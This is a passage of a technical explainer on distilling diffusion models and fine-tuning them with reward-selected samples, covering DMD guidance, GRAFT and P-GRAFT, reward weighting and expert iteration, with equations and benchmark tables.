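At $\omega = 2$, the one-step student has a lower FID than the teacher, but its images are less recognisable. Its inception score, which rises when a classifier identifies the images confidently and they cover many classes, was 75, compared with 140 for the teacher. When the teacher's inception score was also 75, at $\omega = 1.3$, its FID was 2.36, about a third of the student's. With four steps, the student closes most of this gap.

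Consistency models avoid the repeated rounds by learning to jump from any point on a sampling path straight to its end. During distillation, the teacher takes one short step along the path, and the student learns to predict the same final image from the points before and after that step. If the step uses the guided prediction, the student learns guidance too, and it can take the guidance scale as an input.

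Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation*, train a more flexible student that can jump between any two times. It predicts the average velocity $u$ between a time $t$ and an earlier noise level $r$, so a jump is $x_r = x_t - (t-r)\,u$. Differentiating this relation along the path gives the velocity at a single moment:

$$v = u + (t-r)\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

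Training makes the right-hand side match the teacher's velocity at noisy images that the student produces. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the student scored an FID of 2.04 in one step and 1.37 in four, compared with 1.35 for the teacher after 500 evaluations.

This student also takes the guidance scale $w$ as an input. At $w = 1.5$, FID kept improving as Fu and colleagues added steps, but at $w = 2$ it was best with very few steps and worsened with more. They suggest that strong guidance helps one-step generation but amplifies the mismatch between student and teacher over several steps. The best scale therefore depends on how many steps the student will take.

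### The DMD update

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) does not require the student to send each noise to the same image as the teacher. It compares the two distributions of images instead. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, derive the update from reverse KL. Let $x = G_\theta(z)$ be the image that the student makes from noise $z$, $q_\theta$ the distribution of such images, and $p$ the teacher's distribution. The loss is

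$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_z[\log q_\theta(x) - \log p(x)]$$

Changing the weights $\theta$ moves the images and also changes the function $\log q_\theta$. The change in the function averages to zero, because the probabilities under $q_\theta$ always sum to one. Only the effect of moving the images remains:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\big(s_{\text{fake}}(x) - s_{\text{real}}(x)\big)\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

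Here $s_{\text{real}} = \nabla_x \log p$ and $s_{\text{fake}} = \nabla_x \log q_\theta$ are the scores of the two distributions. Training requires only these scores, not the probability of an image.

The scores are unreliable on clean images, because the teacher's distribution gives almost no probability to a poor student's outputs. The training program therefore adds noise to the student's image before computing them. The frozen teacher supplies the real score. The fake score comes from a second diffusion model, which starts as a copy of the teacher and trains continually on the student's latest images. Writing both scores in terms of clean-image estimates gives

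$$s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{fake}} = \frac{a_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,(\hat x_{\text{real}} - \hat x_{\text{fake}})$$

Each update moves the student's image toward the teacher's estimate and away from the fake model's. If the student has several steps, its earlier steps usually produce the training input for a later one, so that training inputs resemble those at sampling time.

On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, without guidance, Yin and colleagues' one-step student scored an FID of 2.62, close to the teacher's 2.32 at 512 evaluations. They also trained the student to reproduce some of the teacher's images from the same starting noise. Without this extra loss, FID rose to 5.61 and the images became less varied.

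For text-to-image models, they left the fake score unguided and replaced the real score with its guided version, $\tilde s_{\text{real}}$. The guided version combines the real scores with the prompt, $s_{\text{real}}(c)$, and without it, $s_{\text{real}}(\varnothing)$, using the usual guidance formula.

"One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation" distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5 into a one-step student twice, each time at a fixed guidance scale. At scale 3, the student had an FID of 11.49, compared with 8.78 for the teacher. At scale 8, the student's FID was 14.93 and the teacher's was 13.45, with nearly equal CLIP scores of 0.320 and 0.322. The student generated an image in 0.09 seconds, compared with 2.59 seconds for the teacher.

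The derivation does not justify this replacement, because guided scores at different noise levels are generally not the scores of noisy versions of a single image distribution. When they are not, no student can match all of them exactly.

### Splitting the update into matching and guidance

*Decoupled DMD* (2025) rearranges the guided update into two terms:

$$\tilde s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{fake}} = \underbrace{s_{\text{real}}(c) - s_{\text{fake}}(c)}_{\text{matching}} + (\omega - 1)\,\underbrace{[s_{\text{real}}(c) - s_{\text{real}}(\varnothing)]}_{\text{guidance}}$$

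The matching term is the original DMD update, and it vanishes when the student's distribution equals the unguided teacher's. Matching that distribution doesn't by itself shrink the guidance term, because the guidance term doesn't contain the fake score.

The earlier example, in which the prompt shifts the mean of a bell curve from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance at 1, shows how the matching and guidance terms interact. Suppose the student produces a curve with mean $m$ and the same variance. At noise variance $\sigma^2$, the matching term is $(1-m)/(1+\sigma^2)$ and the guidance term is $(\omega-1)/(1+\sigma^2)$. The matching term alone would bring the student to the unguided teacher's mean, $m = 1$, while the guidance term alone would keep increasing $m$ without limit. Together they cancel at $m = \omega$, so at $\omega = 4$ the student's mean settles at 4, the same mean that ordinary guided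 sampling produces.

### Which term converts the model to few steps?

*Decoupled DMD* compares students trained with both terms, with guidance alone and with matching alone. Guidance alone quickly produced good few-step images, similar in content to those from the full update, and scored well above matching alone on ImageReward and HPSv2.1. But with further training, the colours became over-saturated, fine-grained noise appeared and training collapsed. The paper concludes that guidance is the "engine" of the conversion to few steps and that matching is a "regularizer" that keeps training stable.

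Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation*, tested the same split on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Their weight $\alpha$ on the guidance term corresponds to $\omega - 1$. They measured agreement with long, detailed prompts (DPG-Bench), predicted human preference (HPSv3, a newer version of HPS) and CLIPScore:

| Model | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 | CLIPScore |
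|---|---|---|---|
| Guided teacher, 100 evaluations | 85.04 | 8.19 | 28.60 |
| Four-step student, both terms | 85.12 | 9.15 | 27.91 |
| Four-step student, guidance only | 3.45 | −10.15 | 14.60 |
| Four-step student, matching only | 70.60 | 7.26 | 25.31 |

The guidance-only scores show that guidance alone is not a usable method, but they come from a collapsed model that may have produced good images earlier in training.

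The best evidence for the engine theory comes from *Decoupled DMD*, which trained a four-step SDXL student with the matching term replaced by a simple penalty. The penalty kept the mean and variance of each generated latent near those of real images. It carries almost no information about how to draw an image, yet training remained stable and the scores stayed fairly high. Image quality was noticeably worse than with the full update. The guidance term can therefore convert a model to few steps when something else keeps training stable. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, also worked as the replacement for a while, but training collapsed after 4,000 updates.

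However, matching can also do the conversion. Liu and colleagues found that students trained only with matching produced images that closely resembled those their teachers produced without guidance. Much of the low score in the table is therefore probably due to the unguided target, which the student reached in four steps. Yin and colleagues' one-step ImageNet student also came close to its unguided teacher, with help from the extra loss.

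Better matching still does not replace guidance. Liu and colleagues added a second matching loss on noisy images outside the student's usual sampling path. Without guidance, this raised HPSv3 from 7.26 to 8.13, almost the guided teacher's score, but raised DPG-Bench only from 70.60 to 72.87. The engine theory is therefore too strong, because either term can produce a few-step model. On text-to-image models, though, the guidance term supplies most of the prompt agreement, and matching keeps it from overshooting.

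It is still unclear why guidance can make this conversion. *Decoupled DMD* suggests that ordinary sampling needs many steps because the model has to decide the composition before it can generate the details that depend on it. Guidance favours particular choices, and a student that has learned those choices in advance can generate everything at once. The paper calls this a strong assumption. If it is correct, few-step generation works partly because the student loses some variety.

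The split is useful because the two terms can use different noise levels. In *Decoupled DMD*, guidance applied only at very high noise mainly changed composition and large areas of colour. Adding lower noise levels brought out edges and textures. At a later step, the composition is already settled, so more guidance at high noise would only exaggerate it. The paper therefore proposes applying guidance only at noise levels below that of the student's current input. Matching still covers all levels, so it can correct faults in colour and composition.

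A four-step student of Lumina-Image-2.0 scored 10.32 on HPSv3 when both terms used all noise levels, 11.08 when both were restricted, and 11.59 when only the guidance term was restricted. Annotators separately ranked images from 500 prompts and put the third version first 59.8% of the time. The DPG-Bench score rose from 83.8 to 85.9 but remained below the 50-step teacher's 87.2.

### Adding guidance after distillation

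Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead leave guidance out of training. In *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models*, they distil the teacher at $\omega = 1$ and apply ordinary guidance to the finished student. They found that guidance makes the teacher's sampling paths more complex and therefore harder to imitate in a few steps. Their student learns only at the few noise levels it will use, following the teacher's whole path from noise to image.

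This makes training fast. For a four-step model on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, Zhou and colleagues report about 6 hours on one A100 graphics card, compared with an estimated upper limit of 4,150 hours for the progressive method of Meng's team. The FID scores were 4.99 and 4.14, respectively.

Users can also still change the scale freely, but each step again takes two evaluations. The next table compares results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at $\omega = 7.5$, with the evaluations counted accordingly:

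| Method | Steps | Evaluations | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive distillation, guidance built in | 4 | 4 | 26.0 | 0.30 |
| | 8 | 8 | 26.9 | 0.30 |
| Distillation at $\omega = 1$, guidance added later | 2 | 4 | 42.9 | 0.24 |
| | 4 | 8 | 24.2 | 0.28 |
| Original model with a fast sampler | 4 | 8 | 31.1 | 0.29 |

With four evaluations, building guidance into the student is clearly better than adding it later. With eight, adding it later gives a better FID but a lower CLIP score, even compared with the original model. This may be because the student is trained to take long steps only with a prompt, whereas guidance also uses its prediction without one. Adding guidance later suits users who need to adjust the guidance scale and can run around eight evaluations, but not one- or two-step generation.

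### How strong teacher guidance reduces variety

Researchers often blame reverse KL for the low variety in DMD students' outputs. *1.x-Distill* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the teacher's guidance is another important cause, especially at high noise, where the student determines the composition.

The variance example from the previous section shows how this can happen. All images have variance 4, those that fit the prompt have variance 1, and $\omega = 2$. Without guidance, the target for the student's variance would be 1 at every noise level. With guidance, the target depends on the noise. At noise variance 1, the guided score corresponds to a total variance (image plus noise) of 1.25, so the DMD update pushes the student's variance toward 0.25. At noise variance 2, the total is 2, so the target is 0. At still higher noise, the total is smaller than the noise variance alone,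 so the update keeps shrinking the student toward a single image. The student's final variance depends on how training weights these noise levels.

Lowering the guidance scale at all times would preserve variety, but Li and colleagues report that it substantially reduces quality. Instead, they turn guidance off only at the noisiest times, above $t = 0.94$, where $t = 1$ is pure noise, and keep $\omega = 7$ at all other times. Quality clearly fell when they moved this threshold below 0.92, so the usable range is narrow.

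Their two-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had a same-prompt LPIPS distance of 0.643, compared with 0.659 for the teacher and 0.630 for TDM, an earlier four-step distribution-matching student. It therefore recovered almost half of the difference between TDM and the teacher. But the two students also differ in other parts of their training, and the direct test of the guidance change used example images, not diversity scores.

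Other results also point to a trade-off. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026), raising the teacher's guidance scale from 1 to 10 in one training target reduced diversity but generally improved prompt agreement. *IB-Flow* (2026) attributes the artefacts of excessive guidance to using one fixed scale throughout and choosing the noise level for guidance at random.

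### Choosing the teacher's scale

A sensible starting point is the guidance scale at which the original model gives the desired images with ordinary sampling, because a DMD student is trained to roughly match the guided teacher. Yin and colleagues used a scale of 3, which gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 its best FID, and 8 for better-looking individual images.

Developers can then do short training runs at a few scales around this value, using the number of sampling steps planned for release. They should measure both prompt agreement and same-prompt diversity, since changing the scale usually improves one and worsens the other. A preference score alone can be misleading. The student that Liu and colleagues trained with both terms scored higher than its teacher on the preference score HPSv3 (9.15 versus 8.19) but lower on CLIPScore.

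If the scale is too low, the student's images resemble those of the unguided teacher. They vary from one noise sample to the next but miss objects, attributes or relations in the prompt. A quick check is to generate images from the same prompts with the original model at $\omega = 1$. If it makes the same mistakes, the student has probably learned its target correctly and needs a higher scale. If the original model does well, the problem lies elsewhere in the distillation.

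If the guidance scale is too high, colours become over-saturated, textures look harsh or greasy, and different noises give nearly the same composition. Image quality may also get worse as the student takes more steps. When repeated compositions are the main problem, turning guidance off at the highest noise levels is worth trying before lowering the scale at all levels. For over-saturated colours, the results on Lumina-Image-2.0 favour restricting guidance at later steps while matching at all noise levels.

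When faults appear and whether they grow can help distinguish a guidance scale that is too high from unstable training. Faults that appear early and then stay constant suggest that the student has converged to an over-guided target. If the variance of the student's latents and the fine-grained noise keep growing, distribution matching is probably failing to limit the effect of guidance. The fake model may then be lagging behind the student, and updating it more often could help without changing the scale.

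## Fine-tuning once on samples selected by reward

Guidance gives a student something to imitate at every denoising step. Best-of-n search gives only finished images and their scores, but that is enough to train on. The simplest way to distil it takes a single round:

1. Generate $M$ images for each prompt with the base model and its usual sampler.
2. Score each image with the reward model.
3. Keep the $K$ highest-scoring images for each prompt and discard the rest.
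4. Fine-tune the model on the kept images and their prompts with the ordinary denoising loss.

No gradient passes through the reward model or the sampler, so the reward can be any function, including a pass/fail test. Sampling, scoring and training can run one after another, so only one model at a time has to fit in memory.

The recipe comes from *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which kept one image per prompt and repeated the steps in a loop, sampling each round from the newly trained model. Its main image experiment repaired Stable Diffusion 1.5's output at 256 by 256 pixels, which is poor even though the model's early training used that resolution. With ten class names such as "cat" and "truck" as prompts and an aesthetic score as the reward, fine-tuning raised the score from 4.63 to 6.14 in 8.4 minutes on one graphics card. DDPO, a policy-gradient method that makes denoising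 steps more likely when they lead to a high reward, needed 415 minutes for similar scores. The test was easy, though, because it used only ten one-word prompts.

The candidates can also come from a stronger model than the student. In a language-model experiment by Dong and colleagues, a 2.7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of 0.74 when trained on selected outputs from a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.21 when trained on its own.

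### How selection reshapes the reward

The kept images follow a distribution with a simple formula, which Anil, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, derive for a general version of the procedure that they call GRAFT. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ survives the selection, averaged over the other candidates that it might compete with. By Bayes' rule, the survivors have density

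$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{a(x)\,p(x)}{\int a(y)\,p(y)\,dy}$$

The selected samples follow the tilted distribution from the first section, with $a(x)$ in place of $\exp(r(x)/\alpha)$. Their distribution is therefore the exact solution to the same KL-regularised problem, with the reward $r(x)$ replaced by $\hat r(x) = \alpha \log a(x)$.

When only the best of $M$ images survives, $x$ has to beat all $M-1$ others. Each of them scores lower with probability $F(x)$, the share of the base model's images that score below $x$. Therefore $a(x) = F(x)^{M-1}$ and

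$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha} = (M-1)\log F(x)$$

The paper's text gives the reshaped reward in this case as $M \log F$, but its general formula gives $(M-1) \log F$, which matches its own example of $\log F$ for $M = 2$. Multiplying $a(x)$ by $p(x)$ and normalising gives the best-of-n density from the first section.

For larger $K$, an image survives if at most $K-1$ of the others beat it:

$$a(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\binom{M-1}{k}\,(1-F(x))^k\,F(x)^{M-1-k}$$

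The values in the table, calculated with this formula, show how much more or less common an image is among the selected samples than under the base model.

| Images kept | Median image | Image at the 90th percentile | Best possible image | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.5 times | 2.9 times | 4 times | 0.64 |
| 25 of 100 | almost 0 | 4.0 times | 4 times | 1.2 |
| 10 of 100 | almost 0 | 4.6 times | 10 times | 2.0 |
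| 1 of 100 | almost 0 | 0.003 times | 100 times | 3.6 |

Keeping the best 25 of 100 images is stricter than keeping the best 1 of 4, although both discard three quarters of the images. The best of four falls below the median reward one time in 16, while the top 25 of 100 almost never include such an image.

Selection depends only on how the samples rank by reward. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) points out, for language models, that any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the best-of-n objective unchanged. A badly scaled reward therefore does no harm, but a sample that scores slightly higher than the others is favored as much as one that scores far higher. The strength of the tilt depends on $M$ and $K$, with no separate $\alpha$ to set.

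Ties in reward between candidates weaken the tilt toward high-reward samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the divergence from the base model never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many candidates there are. A pass/fail reward that half the images pass behaves this way, because once every selected image passes, adding candidates has no further effect.

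Selection can also reproduce the original tilted distribution exactly. Anil and colleagues restate the classical method, which keeps each image with probability $\exp((r(x)-r_{\max})/\alpha)$, where $r_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the reward. When $\alpha$ is small, this method rejects almost every image. Keeping a fixed number of images per prompt avoids that waste.

### A KL penalty without likelihoods

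Reward fine-tuning of language models usually includes a KL penalty, which requires the probability of a finished output under both the old and the new model. For a language model, this probability is the product of the token probabilities. Computing it for a diffusion model would require summing over every denoising path that could end in the same image, which is intractable.

Some methods penalise the divergence between whole denoising paths instead of between final images, because the probabilities of single denoising steps are available. The path divergence is only an upper bound on the divergence between final images, and penalising it changes the result. The ideal solution would start more often from noises that lead to good images, but the sampler always draws its starting noise from the same Gaussian, so the final images do not follow the tilted distribution.

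Selection acts on finished images and doesn't compute probabilities, so the selected images are optimal under a penalty on the images themselves. The fine-tuned model follows the same distribution only if it learns this training data perfectly, and Anil and colleagues find room for improvement there.

### Training only the noisy part of the path

The second method, P-GRAFT, fine-tunes the model only for the early, noisy denoising steps. It saves a partly denoised latent $x_t$ from each run along with the final image. It ranks the final images as before, but keeps the latents that led to the best ones. Training adds more noise to these latents and teaches the model to predict the clean images that came from them. To generate a new image, the fine-tuned model denoises down to level $t$ and the base model runs the remaining steps. With a LoRA, switching models only requires turning the adapter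 off.

The reshaped reward of a latent is the logarithm of its average chance of leading to a surviving image. If $x_t$ contains no information about the final reward, every latent has the same chance and fine-tuning has no effect on the target distribution. If $x_t$ determines the reward, P-GRAFT has the same target as GRAFT. Otherwise, P-GRAFT can favour promising latents but not the better of two images generated from the same latent. With perfect training and a selection rule based only on reward, P-GRAFT therefore could not achieve a higher average reward than GRAFT.

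The case for P-GRAFT is that training is imperfect. Anil and colleagues describe a trade-off between variance and bias. At noisier levels, variance is higher because the final reward is less informative about the latent it came from, but bias is lower because the score the network must learn is simpler and close to that of pure Gaussian noise.

They prove a bound for a process in which the image shrinks by $e^{-t}$ as noise replaces it. The squared gap between the target's score and the Gaussian score, summed over all times after $t$, is at most $e^{-2t}/(1-e^{-2t})$ times the sum before $t$. At $t = 1$, this factor is about 16%. The bound makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because it concerns how complicated the target is and doesn't directly bound the training error.

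Variance is easy to measure. Anil and colleagues stopped sampling at several points, finished it repeatedly from the same latent, and recorded how much the final reward varied:

| Share of denoising steps completed | Reward variance, images | Reward variance, molecules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0193 | 0.1341 |
| One quarter | 0.0080 | 0.1327 |
| Half | 0.0039 | 0.1312 |
| Three quarters | 0.0019 | 0.0848 |

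For images, the first quarter of the steps determines more than half of the variance in prompt agreement. For molecules, where the reward is whether the molecule is chemically stable, the first half determines almost none of the variance in reward. Switching back to the base model early should therefore work reasonably well for images but fail for molecules.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 2

In the main experiment, Anil and colleagues generated 100 images for each of the 1,600 prompts in GenAI-Bench, with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. They kept the 10 images with the highest VQAScore for each prompt and trained a LoRA on them for ten epochs. The table gives VQAScore out of 100 on those prompts and on two prompt sets not used in fine-tuning. It also includes SDXL, a newer and larger model, without fine-tuning.

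| Model | GenAI-Bench (training prompts) | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 66.87 | 69.20 | 73.49 |
| SDXL | 69.69 | 72.98 | 73.90 |
| DDPO | 65.70 | 68.03 | 72.13 |
| GRAFT | 70.51 | 75.69 | 79.85 |
| P-GRAFT, first quarter of the steps | 69.46 | 74.51 | 79.44 |
| P-GRAFT, first half | 71.00 | 75.45 | 80.60 |
| P-GRAFT, first three quarters | 71.94 | 76.12 | 80.96 |

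The improvement transfers to new prompts, where it is larger than on the training prompts. A second model, trained on T2I-CompBench++ with only the best of 4 images per prompt, scored 71.42 on GenAI-Bench, which it had not trained on. This suggests that the models learned to follow prompts better in general.

It is less certain that the images are better. VQAScore was used both to select the training images and to compute every number in the table, including the GenEval column, where GenEval normally uses an object detector. None of the scores measures realism or diversity among images from the same prompt. The candidates were also generated with guidance, and training on guided images can itself strengthen prompt agreement. Training on ten randomly chosen images per prompt would separate that effect from the effect of selection, but the paper does not report such a run.

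P-GRAFT's lead over GRAFT supports the claim about imperfect training, since a perfectly trained GRAFT should score at least as high. In a further test using the best 1 of 100 images, the base model scored 66.32. Using fine-tuned weights for only the first quarter of the steps raised the score to 68.89, while using them for only the last quarter raised it to 67.05. This fits the evidence from *Decoupled DMD* that composition is determined at high noise levels. The noise refiners in a later section restrict the change further, to the starting noise alone.

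The comparison with DDPO needs more caution, because DDPO performed worse than the base model. Anil and colleagues say that the original DDPO experiments used at most 400 prompts and that the method becomes unstable on larger sets. Adding a KL penalty and a separate baseline for each prompt stabilised DDPO but improved results little.

Compute does not explain the difference. The paper estimates that P-GRAFT needs 6.88 million forward passes when it keeps 10 of 100 images, almost all of them for sampling, while DDPO needs 1.02 million. When it keeps 1 of 4 images, P-GRAFT needs 0.30 million and still reached 70.32. Best-of-100 search at 40 steps would use 6.88 million extra passes after about 1,700 images, ignoring guidance and scoring.

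Other experiments show that policy gradients can reach higher rewards when they work. Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Controller*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the HPSv2 reward and measured how often the fine-tuned model outscored the base model on that reward. A LoRA trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, did so 90% of the time, but one trained with a reward-weighted denoising loss did so only 61% of the time. When they trained their own small side network instead of a LoRA, the figures were 70% with PPO and 68% with the weighted loss. *DPOK* (2023) also found that reinforcement learning optimised the reward better than supervised training with a weighted loss. Fine-tuning on selected samples is easier to get working on a large set of prompts, but it probably can't raise the reward as far.

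### Layouts and molecules

Anil and colleagues also applied both methods to page layouts, where the model places blocks such as text and figures. The reward was how well the blocks aligned, which they report as an error, so lower is better. They kept the best half of the samples.

| Model | Alignment error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.094 | 8.32 |
| GRAFT | 0.064 | 10.68 |
| P-GRAFT, first half of the steps | 0.071 | 9.24 |
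| P-GRAFT, first three quarters | 0.053 | 9.91 |

GRAFT and P-GRAFT both improved the reward but worsened FID, so the layouts became tidier but less like those of real documents. P-GRAFT, applied to the first three quarters of the steps, did better than GRAFT on both measures. Leaving the last steps to the base model may help keep the output realistic.

The molecule results are a stricter test of learning. The selected molecules were all stable, so a model that learned perfectly from them would produce only stable molecules. The share of stable molecules was 90.50% for the base model, 90.76% for GRAFT and 92.61% for P-GRAFT over the first three quarters of the steps, although GRAFT used nine times as many samples. P-GRAFT therefore achieved about 22% of the improvement available in its training data, and GRAFT only 3%. Fine-tuning only the first half of the steps gave 90.46%, no improvement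 over the base model, which is consistent with the variance measurements.

These figures include an extra correction procedure at sampling time. Without it, the base model fell to 84.00% and P-GRAFT to 88.36%. Fine-tuning alone thus gave the base model about two thirds of the improvement that the correction gives it, with no extra computation per sample.

### Weighting images instead of selecting them

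Reward-weighted regression keeps every image and multiplies its loss by a weight that rises with the reward. With exponential weights, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\,\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon\|^2\big]$$

Since $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha} = Z\,p^*(x)$, this loss is the ordinary denoising loss on the tilted distribution $p^*$, times a constant for each prompt. The model that minimises it therefore generates $p^*$. Yang and colleagues prove this and extend it to other divergences with other weights. *HIVE* (2023) was an early use of exponential weights, for image editing. In an earlier variant, Lee and colleagues used the reward itself as the weight. *DLPO* (2024) reports that this could make images over-saturated or less photorealistic. One possible cause it mentions is training on a fixed set of generated images, which selection in a single round also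 does.

Weighting has the better target in theory, but it uses a finite set of images less efficiently. Suppose the rewards for one prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and $\alpha = s/2$. The tilted distribution then has an average reward $2s$ above the base model's, at a KL divergence of 2.0. Keeping the top 10 of 100 images has the same divergence but gains only about $1.7s$. However, weighting all 100 images by $w$ gives an effective number of images, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, of about $100\,e^{-4}$, or fewer than two, while selection keeps ten with equal weight. The weighted loss also uses as much compute on images with almost no weight as on those with large weights.

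The one direct comparison favours weighting over selection. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned BAGEL, a model that generates both text and images, on 357,300 of its own samples. Fine-tuning on only the 57% that scored at least 0.5 on a version of VQAScore did worse than reward weighting on every benchmark, and did not beat the base model on GenEval or DPG-Bench. But this selection was weak, because keeping 57% of the images makes each of them at most 1.75 times as common in the training data. A fixed cut-off also keeps every image for an easy prompt and may drop a hard prompt entirely. The result is therefore evidence against fixed thresholds, but not against ranking the images within each prompt.

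Selecting samples by reward can be combined with weighting them by reward. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) generated 100 images per prompt, kept the top 10, and weighted those by reward. It also found that a reward closer to human judgement produced images that matched their prompts better. Uehara and colleagues generally recommend reward-weighted training when the reward is learned from data, because it keeps the model near the base distribution. They add that staying near the base distribution also makes extremely high rewards hard to reach.

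### Choosing the candidates and prompts

**Number of candidates.** With too few candidates, hard prompts are left without a good example. If the base model succeeds one time in 100, four candidates include a success 4% of the time, while 100 candidates include one 63% of the time. On average, though, returns diminish quickly. With one image kept per prompt, GRAFT raised VQAScore from 66.32 to 69.41 using 4 candidates and to 71.20 using 100, so four candidates gave 63% of the improvement with 4% of the samples. A developer could start with four and generate more only for prompts where all four fail.

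Keeping one image per prompt tilts the model most strongly toward high reward, but gives it no examples of how composition can vary for the same prompt. Keeping more lowers the score only slightly. With 100 candidates, P-GRAFT scored 71.79 when it kept 1 image and 71.44 when it kept 25. Keeping around ten seems a sensible default, although these experiments did not measure whether it preserves diversity.

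Several near-copies of one good output can dominate the training set even when $K$ is large. For molecules, Anil and colleagues keep one of each group of identical stable structures. If a structure appears $N$ times, each copy is kept with probability $1/N$, so the reshaped reward falls as a structure becomes more common. Fine-tuning without this step improved stability, but the model produced only a small subset of the molecules it could make before. The share of unique molecules was 95.3% with deduplication, compared with 95.6% for the base model. Images are rarely identical, so the same rule would need a similarity threshold, for example on DINO features.

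**Prompts.** Ranking images across all prompts would mostly select images from easy prompts, because the base model scores higher on them. On GenAI-Bench, it scores 74.83 on basic prompts and 59.19 on advanced ones. When Anil and colleagues ranked images within each prompt, scores on both groups rose by more than five points. Exponential weights can cause a similar imbalance, because prompts with higher rewards receive a larger total weight. Subtracting each prompt's average reward before weighting reduces this imbalance.

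Ranking within a prompt always selects an image, even if every candidate is bad. *CRAFT* (2026) makes it less likely that every candidate is bad by also generating images from refined versions of the prompts, while scoring them against the original wording. It can filter by several rewards together, so an image that exploits a weakness in one reward may fail the filter for another.

Because the selected images are an ordinary dataset, developers can also look through them before training. Dong and colleagues suggest doing this to guard against reward hacking. If the images share an odd style or defect, it takes less work to change the reward or the filter at that stage than after the model has learned the fault.

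## Repeating search and training in a loop

A single round of selection can teach a model only what its own candidates contain. But a model trained on the best of four candidates makes good images somewhat more often, so a second search that starts from the trained model has better candidates to choose from. Expert iteration exploits this by repeating two steps:

1. Search with the current model to produce samples with a higher reward than its ordinary ones.
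2. Train the model to reproduce those samples, then use it for the next search.

The "expert" is the current model combined with search, so it improves whenever the model does. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern to the AlphaGo series of Go-playing programs. RAFT, Dong and colleagues' method from the previous section, is the simplest version for images and uses best-of-n as the search.

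### How quickly selection compounds

Let $F(x)$ again be the share of the base model's images that score below $x$. The best of $n$ images scores below $x$ only if all $n$ do, so after one round of best-of-$n$ the share is $F(x)^n$. If training copies this distribution perfectly, the second round starts from $F^n$ and produces $(F^n)^n = F^{n^2}$. After $k$ rounds the share is $F^{n^k}$, the same as after a single round of best-of-$n^k$.

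The table shows this calculation for best-of-4. KL divergence is in nats, which are units based on the natural logarithm. The values in the last column hold if the base model's rewards are normally distributed.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | KL from the base model | Average reward gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
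| 3 | best of 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 4 | best of 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 |

The main advantage of the loop is that five rounds require only 20 candidates for each training image, while a single round of best-of-1,024 requires 1,024. But the divergence grows by another 1.2 to 1.4 nats in each later round, while the reward gain per round shrinks from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.42.

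Repeating search and training does not increase the reward a model reaches at a given divergence from the original model. *BOND* (2024) tested this on language models, training towards the best of $n$ outputs from a reference copy of the model, with $n$ set to 2 or 4. With a fixed copy, the reward soon levelled off, and it did so earlier for $n = 2$ than for $n = 4$. Replacing the copy with the current model every 1,000 steps kept the reward rising. Both versions had essentially the same reward at the same divergence from the original model.

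Real loops progress more slowly than $n^k$ because training never copies the selected samples perfectly, as the molecule results of Anil and colleagues showed. These errors carry over because each round trains on the previous model's outputs, and selection removes only the errors that lower the reward.

### DAV: searching at every denoising step

Lee and colleagues call their version of the loop DAV, a name that refers to expectation-maximisation. This statistical method alternates between inferring something hidden and refitting the model. In DAV, the hidden part is the path, or sequence of latents, from noise to a high-reward image.

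DAV searches within each path instead of comparing finished images. With $t$ steps remaining, the program draws four candidates for the next latent $x_{t-1}$. If the reward is differentiable, it first shifts the distribution it draws from in the direction that raises the reward of the current clean-image estimate. It then gives each candidate a weight and picks one with probability proportional to that weight:

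$$w = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)}{\hat\eta(x_{t-1}|x_t)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma^{t-1}\,r(\hat x_0(x_{t-1}))}{\alpha}\right)$$

The exponential favours candidates whose clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$ scores well, using that score as a guess at the final reward. The fraction, which is the importance-sampling correction, divides the candidate's probability under the model, $p_\theta$, by its probability under the shifted distribution, $\hat\eta$, so the search does not overuse candidates that the model would rarely produce.

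The discount $\gamma$ weakens the search's preference for high-reward candidates early on, when clean-image estimates are blurry. With the image experiments' values of $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, a one-point advantage in estimated reward multiplies a candidate's odds of being selected by about 3 at the first of the 50 steps. Halfway through, the factor is about 8 million, so the search almost always takes the top candidate.

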